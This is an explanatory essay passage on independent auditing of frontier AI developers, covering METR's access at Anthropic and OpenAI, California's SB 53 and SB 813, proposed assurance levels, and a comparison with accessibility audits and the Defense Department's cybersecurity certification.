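| Library Accessibility Alliance | The product as a library user sees it | The libraries | The Alliance publishes every report and response |

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. Anthropic chose METR, gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish, and could presumably end the arrangement. Doing so just before a critical report would bring bad publicity, which is some protection.

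The right to publish is the strongest part of Anthropic's terms, because a developer that can't veto a report can't suppress it the way a software vendor can suppress an unwelcome audit. Redaction is harder to judge from outside. If an evaluator needed to describe a weakness in the company's security, the company would have a good reason to remove the details, but it might also want to remove the whole finding without a good reason. Readers could more easily tell which the company had done if the evaluator always stated how much was removed and whether the cuts changed its conclusions.

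Delay can matter as much as redaction. If a developer releases a new model every month or two, a report that arrives eight weeks late may describe a model that most customers have stopped using.

The Code is the only one of these AI arrangements that comes close to requiring independent checks. A signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators before release unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has looked for evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to look. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is understandable when so few people can do the work, but a developer may be able to qualify for it by offering terms too poor for any evaluator to accept.

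METR has in the past declined money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. A nonprofit that relies on donations can do this for a few companies, but donations would be an unreliable way to fund audits of a whole industry. METR also still depends on developers for access, and losing that could hurt it more than losing a client would hurt an accessibility firm. Giving several evaluators access at once, as OpenAI has, reduces this problem a little, because an evaluator that is too lenient risks embarrassment when another publishes its findings.

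### Three researchers and their contact with METR

An evaluator inside a company still depends on employees to tell it where to look. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain those employees' position can be. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

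The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI holds information that would help a rival or a hacker, and it is entitled to rules about how staff share it, even with an evaluator it trusts. An employee can break such a rule while trying to do the job well. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these happened, because it doesn't include the messages in question.

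Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with the danger, but not those who report to a private evaluator such as METR. OpenAI announced METR's new role a month after the dismissals. The arrangement will work much better if staff have written permission to speak to the assessors and know in advance what they must not disclose.

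### Proposals for levels and licences

The word "audit" can currently describe anything from a few days with a model to months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thoroughly a claim has been checked. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The levels measure only how thorough the audit was, so a developer could do badly in an audit at the highest level.

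This would correct a weakness in accessibility reports, where "tested by an outside firm" may mean two hours of testing or two months. It might also show readers what auditors cannot yet do, since nobody has audited a frontier developer in a way that could withstand determined deception.

Another proposal would have the state license private verifiers. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. As introduced, it would also have given a certified developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Legislators did not pass it that year.

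Licensing allows specialists to write and update detailed rules faster than a legislature could, and the state can withdraw the licence of a body that does poor work. But developers would choose among the licensed bodies, and if two offer the same legal protection, a developer has an incentive to choose the less demanding one. The state would need some of the in-house expertise that licensing was meant to replace to notice this and act on it.

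In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for legislation that includes outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. A legal duty would remove the developer's power to end the arrangement, but it would not by itself determine who picks the evaluators.

### From self-assessment to certification in American defence

The US Defense Department has already moved from self-assessment to outside certification, on a much larger scale. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. For years the Department mostly relied on the companies' own word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently take basic precautions, such as enforcing strong passwords or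 requiring a second form of identification at login.

The Department then made contractors score themselves and submit the result. Scores range from −203 to a perfect 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company corrected its score only in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with the company under the federal False Claims Act in March 2025.

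The consultant did what an independent checker should do, but the client could keep the result private. The false score stayed in the government's records for another 11 months.

The Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it is introducing in stages between November 2025 and November 2028. Companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most companies that must meet the 110 requirements will need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and government staff will assess the most sensitive cases. A senior official at each company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

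Contractors choose and pay their private assessors, which creates a conflict of interest. The Department reduced it by requiring assessors to be accredited and barring them from certifying companies they helped to prepare. Assessors must also submit their results to a government system, so a client can't hide a failure.

In its 2024 rule, the Department estimated that a small company would pay nearly $105,000 for each three-year cycle with an outside assessor, compared with about $37,000 for assessing itself. These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them. Some 77,000 companies would eventually need the outside assessment. An earlier design would have required outside assessment at every level, but the Department cut this back in 2021, partly to lower the cost for small businesses.

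The inspector general's findings and the MORSECORP case are good evidence that self-assessment was letting false claims through. They don't show that certification will make contractors harder to hack. The programme is too new to tell, and a company could pass its assessment and then let its security weaken. Its assessors also work from a fixed list of 110 requirements that the companies did not write, and AI auditors have no such list.

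### The case against mandatory audits

One argument against requiring independent audits is their expense. Van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* that a proper accessibility audit can take hours or days of specialist work. A small vendor would have to repeat it after every major redesign. If the booking company had to spend its budget on certificates, it might have less left for repairing its forms. This argument is much weaker for the largest AI developers. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, could spend $5 million a year on audits, which is 1% of its revenue. The argument would be stronger if legislators extended the same duty to small developers.

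**Scarce expertise** is a more serious objection, because money can't quickly remove it. Even in accessibility, an established profession with public training, building a process for checking vendors took nearly 80% of one librarian's time for several months, according to Tucker and colleagues. Few people can investigate a frontier AI model, and the developers compete to hire them. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If every developer needed an audit next year, many would use auditors who weren't ready. Even the best accessibility experts make errors, which suggests how poor those audits might be.

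AI may eventually ease the shortage. Van de Hoef and colleagues built a browser extension around a language model and compared its results with earlier expert audits of two pages. It located about 60% of the faulty code but matched only about 20% of the faults to the right WCAG criterion, so they don't consider it reliable enough to support auditors properly. The agents that Mishra and colleagues built did much better. When AI is used to audit AI, however, a model from the same developer might share the faults it is supposed to find.

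Giving an outsider an employee's access increases the risk of leaks, because a spy could bribe that person or a hacker could impersonate them. A stolen copy of a model's weights, or an auditor's notes on how to defeat its safeguards, could be very dangerous. Accessibility auditors rarely handle anything comparable. Having assessors work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk because less material has to leave the company, but it also lets the developer watch what they look at.

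The most difficult objection is that an audit may give people false assurance. A buyer may assume that a product passed on anything an Alliance report doesn't mention, and a customer may not know that the audit of a website covered 88 pages out of 10,000. A legal requirement could make this worse, because a developer that needs a certificate to stay in business mainly wants the certificate and cares less about the evaluator's reputation than one that invites evaluators voluntarily.

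Auditors can limit the damage by listing the gaps on the front page of their reports: the version they tested, the access they asked for and did not get, and the risks they never examined. Lawmakers would also have to avoid giving a clean audit more weight than it deserves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let a developer use its certificate as a defence in court, where the person suing would have to explain why an expert's approval should not count.
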